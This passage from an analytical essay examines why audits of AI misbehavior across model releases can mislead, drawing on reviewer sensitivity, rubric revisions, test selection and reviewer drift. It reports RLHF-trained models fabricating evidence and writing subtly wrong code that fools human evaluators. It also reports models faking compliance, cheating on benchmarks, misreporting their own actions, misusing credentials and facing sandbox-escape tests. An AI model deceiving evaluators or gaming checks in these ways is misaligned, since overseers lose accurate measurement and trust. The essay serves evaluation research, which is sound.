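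The increase was spread across most evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading setups and for nine of the ten programmers, although with so few programmers the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators did not put in less effort on the trained version. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

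Asking the evaluators how sure they were would not have solved the problem. After the model was trained, they called more of its wrong answers to reading questions correct with 100% confidence. On programming tasks, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence.

### The same result as a misbehavior audit

If a developer counts wrong answers as misbehavior, the reviewers' sensitivity is the share of wrong answers they reject. Sensitivity fell from 59.0% to 34.9% in the first reading setup (a relative fall of 41%), from 53.3% to 29.8% in the second (44%), and from 70.4% to 52.1% in programming (26%).

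The apparent misbehavior rate, the share of answers that evaluators did not approve, fell by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points while the true rate barely moved. A miss lowers the apparent rate and a false alarm raises it, but both raise the overall error, so comparing the two changes shows how much of the fall came from misses. In programming, the apparent rate fell by 14.3 points and overall error rose by 14.4, so almost every additional mistake was a miss. With the general reward, there were about 8 more misses and 1 fewer false alarm per 100 answers.

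With the task-specific reward, evaluators made about 11 more misses per 100 answers, but also about 5 more false alarms. They had become worse at recognizing right answers as well as wrong ones, and the false alarms hid almost half of the effect of the misses. Of the three setups, this one had the largest increase in mistakes and the smallest fall in the apparent rate. After training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. (Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, which adds some false alarms.)

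Calculating the rates requires an estimate of how many answers were wrong. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tested the pre-RLHF programming model that Wen and colleagues had released. It solved 35% of the problems, similar to the original result. The table assumes that 65% of programs were wrong both before and after training, and that evaluators initially accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs. The other numbers then follow from the reported changes in approval and error.

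| Per 1,000 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 650 | 650 |
| Wrong programs that evaluators rejected | 458 | 314 |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 192 | 336 |
| Correct programs that evaluators rejected | 121 | 121 |
| All rejections | 579 | 435 |
| Apparent misbehavior rate | 57.9% | 43.5% |
| True misbehavior rate | 65% | 65% |

The developer would report that failures had fallen by a quarter even though nothing had improved. This rough estimate implies a sensitivity of 48% after training, slightly below the 52% that Wen and colleagues measured on problems both versions failed.

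Real misbehavior is much rarer than wrong answers were in this experiment. If false alarms were negligible, the same falls in sensitivity would make misbehavior appear to drop by 26% to 44% when it had not changed. That is a large error when comparing releases, but it is smaller than the 56% decline in deception that OpenAI measured between o3 and GPT-5.

### Why the wrong answers were harder to catch

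Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. In one case, it began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's tests, even when they were worse than the original model's. For one problem, the original program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%, but only the original program failed any of the evaluator's own tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also more complex and less neatly divided into functions, so evaluators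 had trouble following the logic and relied more on tests.

The choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of for human approval, correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less, though this check used a smaller sample of 160 questions.

In the programming task, the reward closely resembled the evaluators' method of checking. It correlated with their judgments about as well as their judgments correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49). If a developer trains a model against the same checks that reviewers later use in an audit, those checks should therefore become less sensitive.

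### Objections to the training setup

Chandna and colleagues argue that the training was too flawed to represent normal practice. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could learn which arguments sounded convincing but could not check whether they were true.

The model in training received little more, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to answer the question. With so little information, the model could hardly become more accurate but could still become more persuasive.

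Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they shortened the passages again and kept the new model and prompt, accuracy dropped sharply without a return of the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness. The newer model or the new prompt was apparently enough to remove that pattern.

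The original paper's first author told the critics that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research had lacked it too. The original authors also defended the flaws as deliberate, saying they simulated reviewers without time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in that earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the missing passages.

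The critics are right that the experiment does not show what ordinary RLHF does to a model, and their corrected run suggests that the effect may be much smaller or absent when a model has what it needs to answer correctly. However, they did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the programming problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which could have encouraged dense code, but the critics did not test how much this mattered.

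The result that matters most for comparing releases holds regardless of how the trained models came about. The same pool of evaluators, working under the same rules and unaware of which version they were judging, caught a smaller share of one version's errors than of the other's. Human sensitivity to errors can therefore differ between two versions of one model even when the reviewers have not changed. The experiment cannot show how often this happens between commercial releases.

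### How closely the experiment resembles an audit

The evaluators had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes. They could look up a few details at most, so a persuasive argument could sway them more easily. Reviewers with an hour would presumably miss fewer errors from both versions, but it is unclear whether the gap between the versions would close, because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. They also did not compare more and less skilled evaluators.

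The evaluators judged correctness, not deception. A model can be wrong without misrepresenting anything, and a reviewer looking for deception may look for different clues, such as a false claim to have run a test. Still, invented evidence is close to what OpenAI counts as deception, and it helped fool the reading evaluators.

Sensitivity can also fall because the mix of failures changes, which Wen and colleagues ruled out by using only questions that both versions failed. Suppose an old release produces 150 obvious failures and 50 subtle ones in 10,000 conversations, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious failures and 40% of the subtle ones. They catch 155 of the 200, a sensitivity of 78%. If the developer then fixes 100 of the obvious failures, reviewers catch 65 of the remaining 100, a sensitivity of 65%. Reported failures fall by 58% and actual failures by 50%, although no failure has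 become harder to spot. This could happen with any successful round of safety training, even if the reward has no flaw.

### Evidence from 2025

The closest later evidence comes from language models used as graders. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had a range of models check answers written by weaker and stronger models. The graders were better at rejecting the weaker models' wrong answers, which more often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions. This held across three subject areas and for nearly all graders, and it matches what Wen and colleagues saw in their untrained reading model.

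The graders also accepted correct answers more reliably when a stronger model had written them. In audit terms, specificity rises with the stronger model while sensitivity falls, and both changes would lead a developer replacing a weak model with a stronger one to overstate the improvement. But the study's graders were not people, and it compared models of different ability rather than successive releases of one model.

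In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. They also reported being overwhelmed by the work, which may have affected their judgments. If a new model version writes longer, more formal answers with more citations, reviewers who rely on those cues could miss more of its errors. The study did not compare model versions to test this.

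*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became more common. On political questions, for instance, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. This supports the broader claim that approval can rise while honesty falls. It is weaker evidence about reviewer error, because a high satisfaction rating doesn't necessarily mean the evaluator judged the response accurate.

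*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such effect for a different behavior, "faking," in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that would not work. Models trained on human preferences faked slightly less often than models that had only learned to imitate examples, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). With only six models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The paper measured how often models faked, not how often people noticed, so its result does not contradict Wen and colleagues.

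### Whether assistance restores accuracy

Help from a language model can improve human judgment on this kind of task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answering QuALITY questions under a time limit did poorly alone and substantially better with a model's help, although they still did worse than the best human teams without a time limit. That model was helping people find an answer, whereas Wen and colleagues tested whether people could resist an argument for a wrong one. They note that most research on assisting evaluators has not tested its methods on misleading errors.

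The researchers also tested one automated detector, which looks for signs of a flawed answer in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A developer who gives reviewers a new tool would therefore need to measure the reviewers' sensitivity with it on both releases, because a tool that catches the old model's errors may miss the new model's.

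## Revised rubrics for ChatGPT's mental-health conversations

Wen and colleagues could check their evaluators against answers known to be correct. Conversations with people in mental distress have no such answers, so the rubric has to define a good response. Developers keep revising their rubrics, and a revision can change the measured rate even if the model and the reviewers stay the same.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad responses. It used these guides to train and evaluate the model. The guides cover self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and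 severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania.

### Three measurements with different baselines

OpenAI estimates from real traffic that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65% to 80%. Clinicians also rated 1,814 responses in difficult conversations, and a grader scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each domain.

| | Real traffic | Clinicians | Automated tests |
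|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5 of August 15 | GPT-4o, an older model | GPT-5 of August 15 |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer failures | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% compliant (89% fewer) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% compliant (61% fewer) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% compliant (94% fewer) |

These three figures give inconsistent results when combined as estimates of one improvement. On psychosis and mania, the October model had 39% fewer failures than GPT-4o and 65% fewer than the August model. If both percentages measured the same thing, the August model would have failed 74% more often than GPT-4o (0.61 ÷ 0.35 = 1.74). Replacing the 65% traffic estimate with the automated result would mean the August model failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o. Neither result is a safe conclusion about the August model.

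Part of the inconsistency comes from how the test conversations were chosen. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the automated tests focus on cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such a test makes a new model look better even if it fails just as often overall. Suppose an old model and a new model each fail in 5% of conversations, but only half of the conversations where the old model fails also make the new one fail. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails half the time. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and the same caution applies to the size of the improvement.

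The real-traffic figures also reflect changes other than the new model. OpenAI attributes the self-harm reduction to both the improved model and additional safeguards. It had also begun routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Safeguards benefit users as much as a better model does, but a comparison of two models should exclude their effect.

Even when the October system is compared with the same August model, the size of the improvement depends on the test. On the addendum's two other self-harm tests, failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% for users' intent, a 47% reduction, and from 19.5% to 11.0% for instructions, a 44% reduction. The reduction was 61% on the report's own self-harm test and 65% in real traffic.

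OpenAI also describes apparently the same mental-health test in two ways. In the report, the scores of 27% and 92% are rates of compliance with desired behavior, while in the addendum, nearly identical scores (27.3% and 92.6%) are the share of responses without disallowed content. These standards differ because a response can avoid everything the policy forbids and still fall short of the desired behavior.

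### What agreement of 71 to 77% implies

The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they called responses undesirable, which OpenAI does not publish. Two clinicians who each called a random 20% of responses undesirable would agree 68% of the time. If each called a random half undesirable, they would agree only 50% of the time.

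Agreement gives a rough idea of reviewer error if every response has a right label, the clinicians err independently, and their sensitivity and specificity are both equal to some number *a*. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 71% implies that *a* is about 82%, and agreement of 77% implies that it is about 87%. Youden's J would be between 0.65 and 0.73, so the clinicians would measure only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the true difference between the models.

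This could explain some of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the larger ones. If *a* is 85% and half of GPT-4o's responses really were undesirable, the clinicians would measure 50%, because their misses and false alarms cancel. A 39% fall would bring the measured rate to 30.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 22% and a true reduction of 56%.

This calculation assumes that every response has a right label, and that assumption is its weak point. OpenAI notes that even experts sometimes disagree about the best response. For example, one psychiatrist may want the model to contradict a delusion directly, while another may want it to acknowledge the fear first. If the experts' disagreements are like this, there is no single true rate to recover, and a different group of clinicians could have found a different reduction.

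The clinicians' samples are also fairly small. If half of the 677 responses about psychosis and mania came from each model, and the clinicians rejected half of GPT-4o's responses, the 39% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 50%. The interval for self-harm would be about 40% to 62%. These intervals overlap, so the apparently greater progress on self-harm may be due to chance.

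### Rare conversations and changing tools

A developer has to find the relevant conversations before it can estimate a rate from real traffic. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%, and signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%. It warns that at rates this low, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported figures. It also has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

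Those false positives can change the measured failure rate as well as the estimate of how many users are in distress. Suppose 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 80 of them but wrongly flags another 100 messages. If the model responds badly to 24 of the 80 real cases and 2 of the 100 false positives, its measured failure rate is 26 out of 180, or 14.4%.

If the detector's specificity falls from 99.99% to 99.98%, it wrongly flags 200 messages instead of 100. If 4 of those 200 messages get bad responses, the overall failure rate is 28 out of 280, or 10%. That is 31% lower than before, although the model is the same, because the detector has added easy conversations to the sample. Developers could dilute the sample in the same way by widening their definition of a sensitive conversation.

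OpenAI cautions that its taxonomies and measurement tools evolve, so future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones. It does not say whether it applied the same version of the detector and taxonomy to both the August and October traffic. If it used different versions, some of the 65% to 80% reductions could come from the change in measurement.

### Changing the definition and changing the errors

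Many rubric revisions both redefine what reviewers are supposed to count and clarify the instructions. The new definition changes the true rate. Clearer instructions change how often reviewers make mistakes, and therefore their sensitivity or specificity, without changing the true rate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic reran its check for cheating on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, with an improved detector. The new detector found three cases that the original had missed. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The detector had become more sensitive, but the definition of cheating apparently stayed the same, so the correction changed only the detector's errors.

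Anthropic took a different approach to a second configuration, in which several agents worked together. It reran the 11 problems that the improved detector flagged, with the leaked answers blocked. Eight of the new answers were still correct, so the score fell by 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. Among the single-agent configurations, Anthropic rechecked only the one with the best score, so the published results now come from two versions of the detector. This creates a tiny differential error against the configuration that Anthropic examined more carefully.

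A change of definition can have much larger effects. For example, a developer's old rubric might count a response as misbehavior only if the model encourages a user to give up friends or family. The new rubric might also count milder responses, in which the model accepts a user's claim to prefer it to people and says nothing about other relationships. In a sample of 10,000 responses from the old release, 200 might break the old rule and another 300 might break only the new one.

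Under the old rubric, reviewers catch 160 of the 200 serious cases and wrongly flag 49 acceptable responses. Under the new rubric, they still catch 160 serious cases but only half of the milder ones, and their false-alarm rate doubles to 1% because the wording is vaguer. The next release has 100 serious cases and 200 milder ones, and reviewers detect each kind at the same rate as before.

| Per 10,000 responses | Old release, old rubric | Old release, new rubric | New release, new rubric |
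|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehavior under that rubric | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Caught | 160 | 310 | 180 |
| Wrongly labeled | 49 | 95 | 97 |
| Apparent rate | 2.09% | 4.05% | 2.77% |
| True rate | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The revision nearly doubles the old release's apparent rate, from 2.09% to 4.05%, although the responses are the same. The wider definition would have raised the rate to 4.48% if reviewers' error rates had not changed. The new error rates lower that figure by about 0.4 points because they add more misses than false alarms.

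A developer who compares the new release with the old published figure would report a 33% increase in misbehavior. Rescoring the old sample under the new rubric gives a 32% decrease instead, which corrects for the change of definition but not for reviewer error. The true decrease is 40% under the new definition and 50% under the old one, so a developer should state which definition a reported reduction uses.

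Reviewers' error rates also depend on the rubric. Suppose that 40 of the 49 false alarms under the old rubric fell on the milder responses. Those 40 labels are correct under the new definition. The sensitivity of the same 209 labels then falls from 80% to 40%, and their specificity rises from 99.5% to 99.9%. A developer who revises the rubric therefore can't keep using the old error estimates, even if the reviewers would label every response the same way.

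OpenAI's automated tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August model came out, so OpenAI ran that model on them later, which is equivalent to rescoring it. Both scores in the rise from 27% to 92% therefore come from the same rubric.

However, OpenAI trained the October model with the taxonomies and released the August model before these tests existed. Some of the 65-point gain may come from training the new model to meet a standard that the old one was not trained to meet. Whether that makes users safer depends on whether the standard is good. The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that it is, because they show that people judged the new model's responses to be better. The ratings are not fully independent, since clinicians from the same network wrote ideal responses and advised OpenAI on its approach. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which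 model had written each response.

### Categories that merge, move or change names

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows how quickly the categories can change. OpenAI had scored the October 2025 model separately on non-violent hate (85.3% of responses passed), threatening hate (79.1%) and threatening harassment (70.6%). By May 2026 it had merged "hate" and "harassment" into a single test to remove overlaps, and GPT-5.5 Instant passed 82.7% of it. That score is not comparable with any of the earlier ones because it is an average over a different set of prompts.

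OpenAI also renamed "violence" to "gore" and says that only the name changed. It avoids the main problem with the merger by giving scores for three earlier models in the merged category, so readers can compare all four models. Those scores come from the latest versions of the earlier models, so they may differ slightly from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

OpenAI used an exact McNemar's test to decide which changes from GPT-5.3 Instant were larger than chance would explain. The test uses only the prompts that both models answered but only one passed, and checks whether they divide between the two models more unevenly than fair coin tosses would.

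For example, suppose that among 300 prompts, only the old model passes on 25 and only the new model passes on 10. The pass rate has fallen by 5 points. Under McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 1.7% if the models are equally likely to pass. Pairing makes the test sensitive because both models face the same prompts, so difficulty doesn't differ between them. But the test doesn't account for errors in the grader's labels. If 15 of the new model's 25 apparent failures were false alarms, the real split would be 10 to 10, and the statistically significant result would be due to the grader making more errors on the new model's responses.

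OpenAI found that the pass rate fell significantly in two categories, from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. It calls the models comparable in the other six because the differences were not significant. That is too generous, since the pass rate for hate fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, a bigger drop than for sexual content, and the failure rate rose by 80%.

The hate test may be too small to show a difference. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but these scores would fit 47 and 43 passes out of 52. In that case, the net loss is only four prompts and the lowest possible p-value is 0.125, so the drop could not have been statistically significant. A larger test might also show that the decline is not real, since OpenAI had traced a similar drop on hate for GPT-5.5 to a grader that mistook acceptable translations for violations.

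The mental-health tests changed more fundamentally. In October 2025, the model replied within a fixed dialogue. By May 2026, OpenAI was using simulated users who respond to what the model says, and its graders checked every reply instead of only the last one. If a model has a 1% chance of a bad reply at each of 10 turns, 99% of its final replies are acceptable, but only about 90% of its conversations contain no bad reply. OpenAI does not make clear whether one bad reply fails the whole conversation or counts as one message among many, and the two methods could give very different scores.

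On the new test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 81.8% and its successors scored between 99.9% and 100%. If the October model's 92.6% were added to the start of that series, the scores would appear to fall sharply and then recover, but a reader could not tell how much of the fall, if any, came from the model rather than the change of test.

The effect of a revision is easier to see in HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions, because OpenAI published results for all four models under both the old and new methods. OpenAI had found that longer answers earn higher scores, so it added a correction for length. Without the correction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.9 points below GPT-5.1 Instant (47.9 against 50.8). With it, both scored 49.6, so the apparent decline came from shorter answers. If OpenAI had corrected only its newest model's score, readers could not have separated the effect of the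 new scoring from a change in the model.

### Changes in Anthropic's behavioral audit

Anthropic compares its models' behavior mainly through an automated audit. One language model, the investigator, places the model under study in a simulated scenario and tries to bring out bad behavior. Another model, the judge, scores the result on several dozen dimensions. The number of scenarios grew quickly during 2026, according to Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), and Claude Opus 4.8, and to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card.

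| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios | Sessions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | about 1,150 | 2,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | about 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Opus 5 | July | about 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | about 2,100 | 4,100 |

Anthropic describes the May audit as the same version it had used for Mythos Preview. But if the April figure is right, the list had already grown by about 150 scenarios, and Anthropic mentions adding only 23. Those 23 began from real sessions that gave the model a good opportunity to undermine Anthropic's safety work. By July, the audit had 163 such scenarios. In September, Anthropic added others to see whether models would try to break out of the isolated computers used for testing.

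Adding harder scenarios can raise a model's average score for misbehavior even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Valid comparisons therefore require rerunning the older models whenever the list of scenarios changes.

Anthropic appears to do this, though it only implies the reruns. Each card gives the number of sessions "per target model" and plots the new model beside older ones. Opus 4.8 had about 2,600 sessions in its own card, so it would have needed new sessions to reach the roughly 3,200 per model in July. In a separate comparison, Anthropic explicitly says it collected fresh responses from Opus 5 on the same coding tasks as Mythos 5.1 and had one judge grade both.

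The investigators also changed from card to card. In May, Anthropic used two and found that switching between them would not have reversed any significant difference between models. This is evidence that the choice of investigator did not determine the results, but it doesn't test the judge. Mythos 5 was the judge in both July and September. It scored Opus 5 as better behaved than itself in July, and the order was the same in September with about 500 more scenarios. The added scenarios therefore don't seem to have affected the ranking, and if Mythos 5's scores were biased in its own favor, the bias was too small to put it ahead.

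Some scenarios continue real sessions in which earlier models behaved recklessly. These scenarios could favor newer models for the same reason that OpenAI's tests of known failures could. Anthropic limits its use of real sessions, partly because a transcript written by one model differs from what a newer model would have written.

Anthropic came closer to holding everything fixed when it reviewed its models' behavior during training. It used the same judge for every model released since Opus 4.6 to flag episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments that the earliest models had also used, the judge flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It flagged only clear-cut cases, so it could have missed subtler misreporting.

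In the same review, the measured rate of misuse depended heavily on which environments were searched, even with a fixed classifier. Anthropic found no misuse of passwords or other credentials by Mythos 5.1 in the environments shared with the earliest models, where every model's rate was below 0.01%. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training environments, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. Comparing that figure with the older models' rates on the shared environments would suggest at least a fortyfold increase, but comparing all the models on the shared environments shows no increase.

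## Reviewers whose standards shift and pools whose members change

Even with one rubric for every release, reviewers can change their standards or leave the team.

### When misbehavior becomes rarer

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people keep a standard fixed when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the first of seven studies, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps, reaching 6% by dot 351.

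The first group judged the last 200 dots just as it had judged the first 200. The second group called more of the in-between dots blue at the end than at the beginning. The researchers named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. As examples of a category become less common, people widen it to include cases they used to leave out.

The same thing happened with judgments closer to a misbehavior review. In one study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some students saw the share of unethical proposals fall from one-third to about 4%, and they became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching. In another study, 48 students judged computer-generated faces, and those who saw fewer threatening faces became more likely to judge neutral ones as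 threatening.

The effect still appeared when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. In a study of 91 students, the researchers asked one group to answer consistently. They gave another group the same instruction and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. Compared with no instruction, the estimated effect was about 27% larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with the instruction and the prize. The prize was small and few people could win it, so better pay might reduce the effect further.

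If reviewers behave like these students, a real decline in misbehavior will look smaller than it is. Suppose 10,000 conversations from an old release include 200 with real misbehavior and 500 borderline ones that are acceptable under the rubric. The new release has 100 with real misbehavior and still 500 borderline ones. The table shows three ways the reviewers might respond.

| | Misbehavior caught | Borderline cases flagged | Other false alarms | Apparent rate | Change |
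|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 160 of 200 | 45 of 500 | 4 | 2.09% | |
| New release, same standard | 80 of 100 | 45 of 500 | 4 | 1.29% | −38% |
| New release, wider standard | 85 of 100 | 120 of 500 | 4 | 2.09% | 0% |
| New release, narrower standard | 65 of 100 | 15 of 500 | 4 | 0.84% | −60% |

With the wider standard, the developer measures no change even though misbehavior has halved. Specificity has fallen only from 99.5% to about 98.7%. Youden's J has risen from 0.795 to about 0.84, because the wider standard also catches a slightly larger share of real misbehavior.

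The numbers in the table are invented, and we can't get real ones from the experiments. Levari and colleagues could not calculate ordinary error rates because, as they note, there is no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. Their categories also started out common, whereas misbehavior in a random sample of conversations might fall from 2% to 1%, and the person reading it may not notice a difference. The experiments are more like a filtered queue. If a grader picks out suspicious conversations for people to check, half of the queue might be real misbehavior for the old release and a tenth for the new one.

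### Feedback can push the standard the other way

Older research on rare targets had found the opposite. When the prevalence of guns and knives in a simulated baggage check fell from 50% to 2%, people missed many more of them. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed that the same people can produce both results on the same task.

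Online participants judged whether dots were blue in two rounds of 600, and the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. In one round, participants learned after every dot whether they had been right. Once blue became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue in the round without feedback. They called fewer blue in the round with feedback, and even missed some of the bluest dots. In both rounds, their ability to tell the colors apart barely changed, but they changed how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

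Lyu and colleagues suggest this happens because people monitor whatever they can see. Someone without feedback notices they are saying "blue" less often, suspects they have become too strict, and compensates. Someone with feedback notices that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, which is bound to happen when targets are rare, and becomes more cautious.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on how a developer manages its reviewers. Reviewers who get no feedback may widen their standard as models improve, as in the third row of the table. Reviewers whose supervisor returns their false alarms may narrow it, as in the last row, and the developer then reports a 60% decline when the true decline is 50%. Giving feedback is normally considered good practice, but starting it between two releases changes the measurement.

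The widening doesn't always occur. In a second experiment, 48 people judged rounded or bumpy shapes, and the widening appeared only among those who did the round without feedback first. Those who had just finished a round with feedback kept their cautious standard. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who became more cautious with feedback but did not shift without it. Trained reviewers with a detailed rubric might be more like the examiners than like students judging dots, but nobody has tested this with reviewers of AI conversations.

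### Why the standard moves

Later work has repeated the basic finding and offered simpler explanations for it. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that it also occurs when people judge whether women's bodies are overweight. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, describes two experiments that reproduced the color shift and found that a theory from 1965 predicts its size and timing. The theory is Allen Parducci's range-frequency model, in which a person's judgment of an item combines two comparisons:

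judgment = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank

The first is how far the item lies along the range from the mildest to the most extreme example the person has seen. The second is the share of those examples that the item exceeds. The weight w sets the balance between them.

Suppose a conversation lies halfway between the mildest and the worst in a reviewer's queue, and w is 0.5. If half of the queue is worse, the conversation's rank is 0.5 and the reviewer's judgment is 0.5. If only 6% is worse, its rank is 0.94 and the judgment rises to 0.72. The same conversation now seems worse to the reviewer, who has not consciously changed the rule.

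A related explanation is that each judgment is always pulled by the few before it, even when prevalence is stable. Both accounts treat the shift as an ordinary effect of context, which fits the finding that warnings don't prevent it. They also imply that a developer can reduce it by controlling what reviewers see. Levari seems to have come to a similar view, judging by the title of a 2022 paper of his listed on PhilArchive, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change: Universal or Context-Dependent?* mentions other findings in which social context shaped the effect, so the effect may vary with the kind of judgment.

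The practical remedy is the even spread that protected Naboulsi's comparisons, which a developer can achieve by putting conversations from both releases in one queue, in random order, without telling reviewers which release each came from. When the old release is no longer available for fresh labeling, a developer can add known cases of misbehavior to keep the mix of cases steady. Lyu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for radiologists, with immediate feedback on the added cases, but warn that the effects of such occasional feedback are unknown.

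### Hidden repeats

Drift is also measurable in ordinary labeling work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of it as annoying or legitimate, in two batches of 500 on different days, without knowing which came from 2019 and which from 2026. People's labels can shift with how common a category is, so the researchers kept some 2019 uses in the second batch even though they were mainly interested in 2026.

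To check for drift, the researchers hid repeats in each batch by showing 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence again later under new identifiers, for a total of 80 repeats per person. An annotator whose labels change mostly in one direction has shifted standards, while one whose labels change equally often in both directions is only inconsistent.

The first annotator gave the same label 61 times out of 80. Three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed away from it, which looks like noise. The second annotator gave the same label 67 times, with two changes to "annoying" and none away from it. Neither result suggests much drift.

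The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but was flat within each batch. Both batches contained the same kinds of papers in almost the same proportions, so a change in the material probably didn't cause the rise. If the annotator had been reviewing two releases of a model, the developer would have reported a 79% increase in misbehavior.

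Chance could explain part of the jump, which was from roughly 14 labels out of 252 in the first batch to 40 out of 400 in the second. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 8.5 points. The repeated items could not show whether the annotator's standards had changed between batches, because each one appeared in the same batch as its original. To test for that, the researchers would have needed to put items from the first batch into the second.

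Even then, 80 repeats would have been too few. A rise from 5.6% to 10.0% adds between three and four positive labels per 80 items. If four labels changed, all in the same direction, an exact McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. It would take at least six such changes, with none in the other direction, to bring the p-value below 0.05. A developer whose reviewers flag 2% of conversations would learn even less from repeating ordinary conversations, and should mostly repeat borderline cases.

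Hidden repeats have other limits. A reviewer who remembers an item may repeat the old label out of habit, which hides drift. A reviewer who makes the same mistake both times looks reliable. And because repeats compare reviewers only with themselves, they can't detect a change in standards when one reviewer replaces another.

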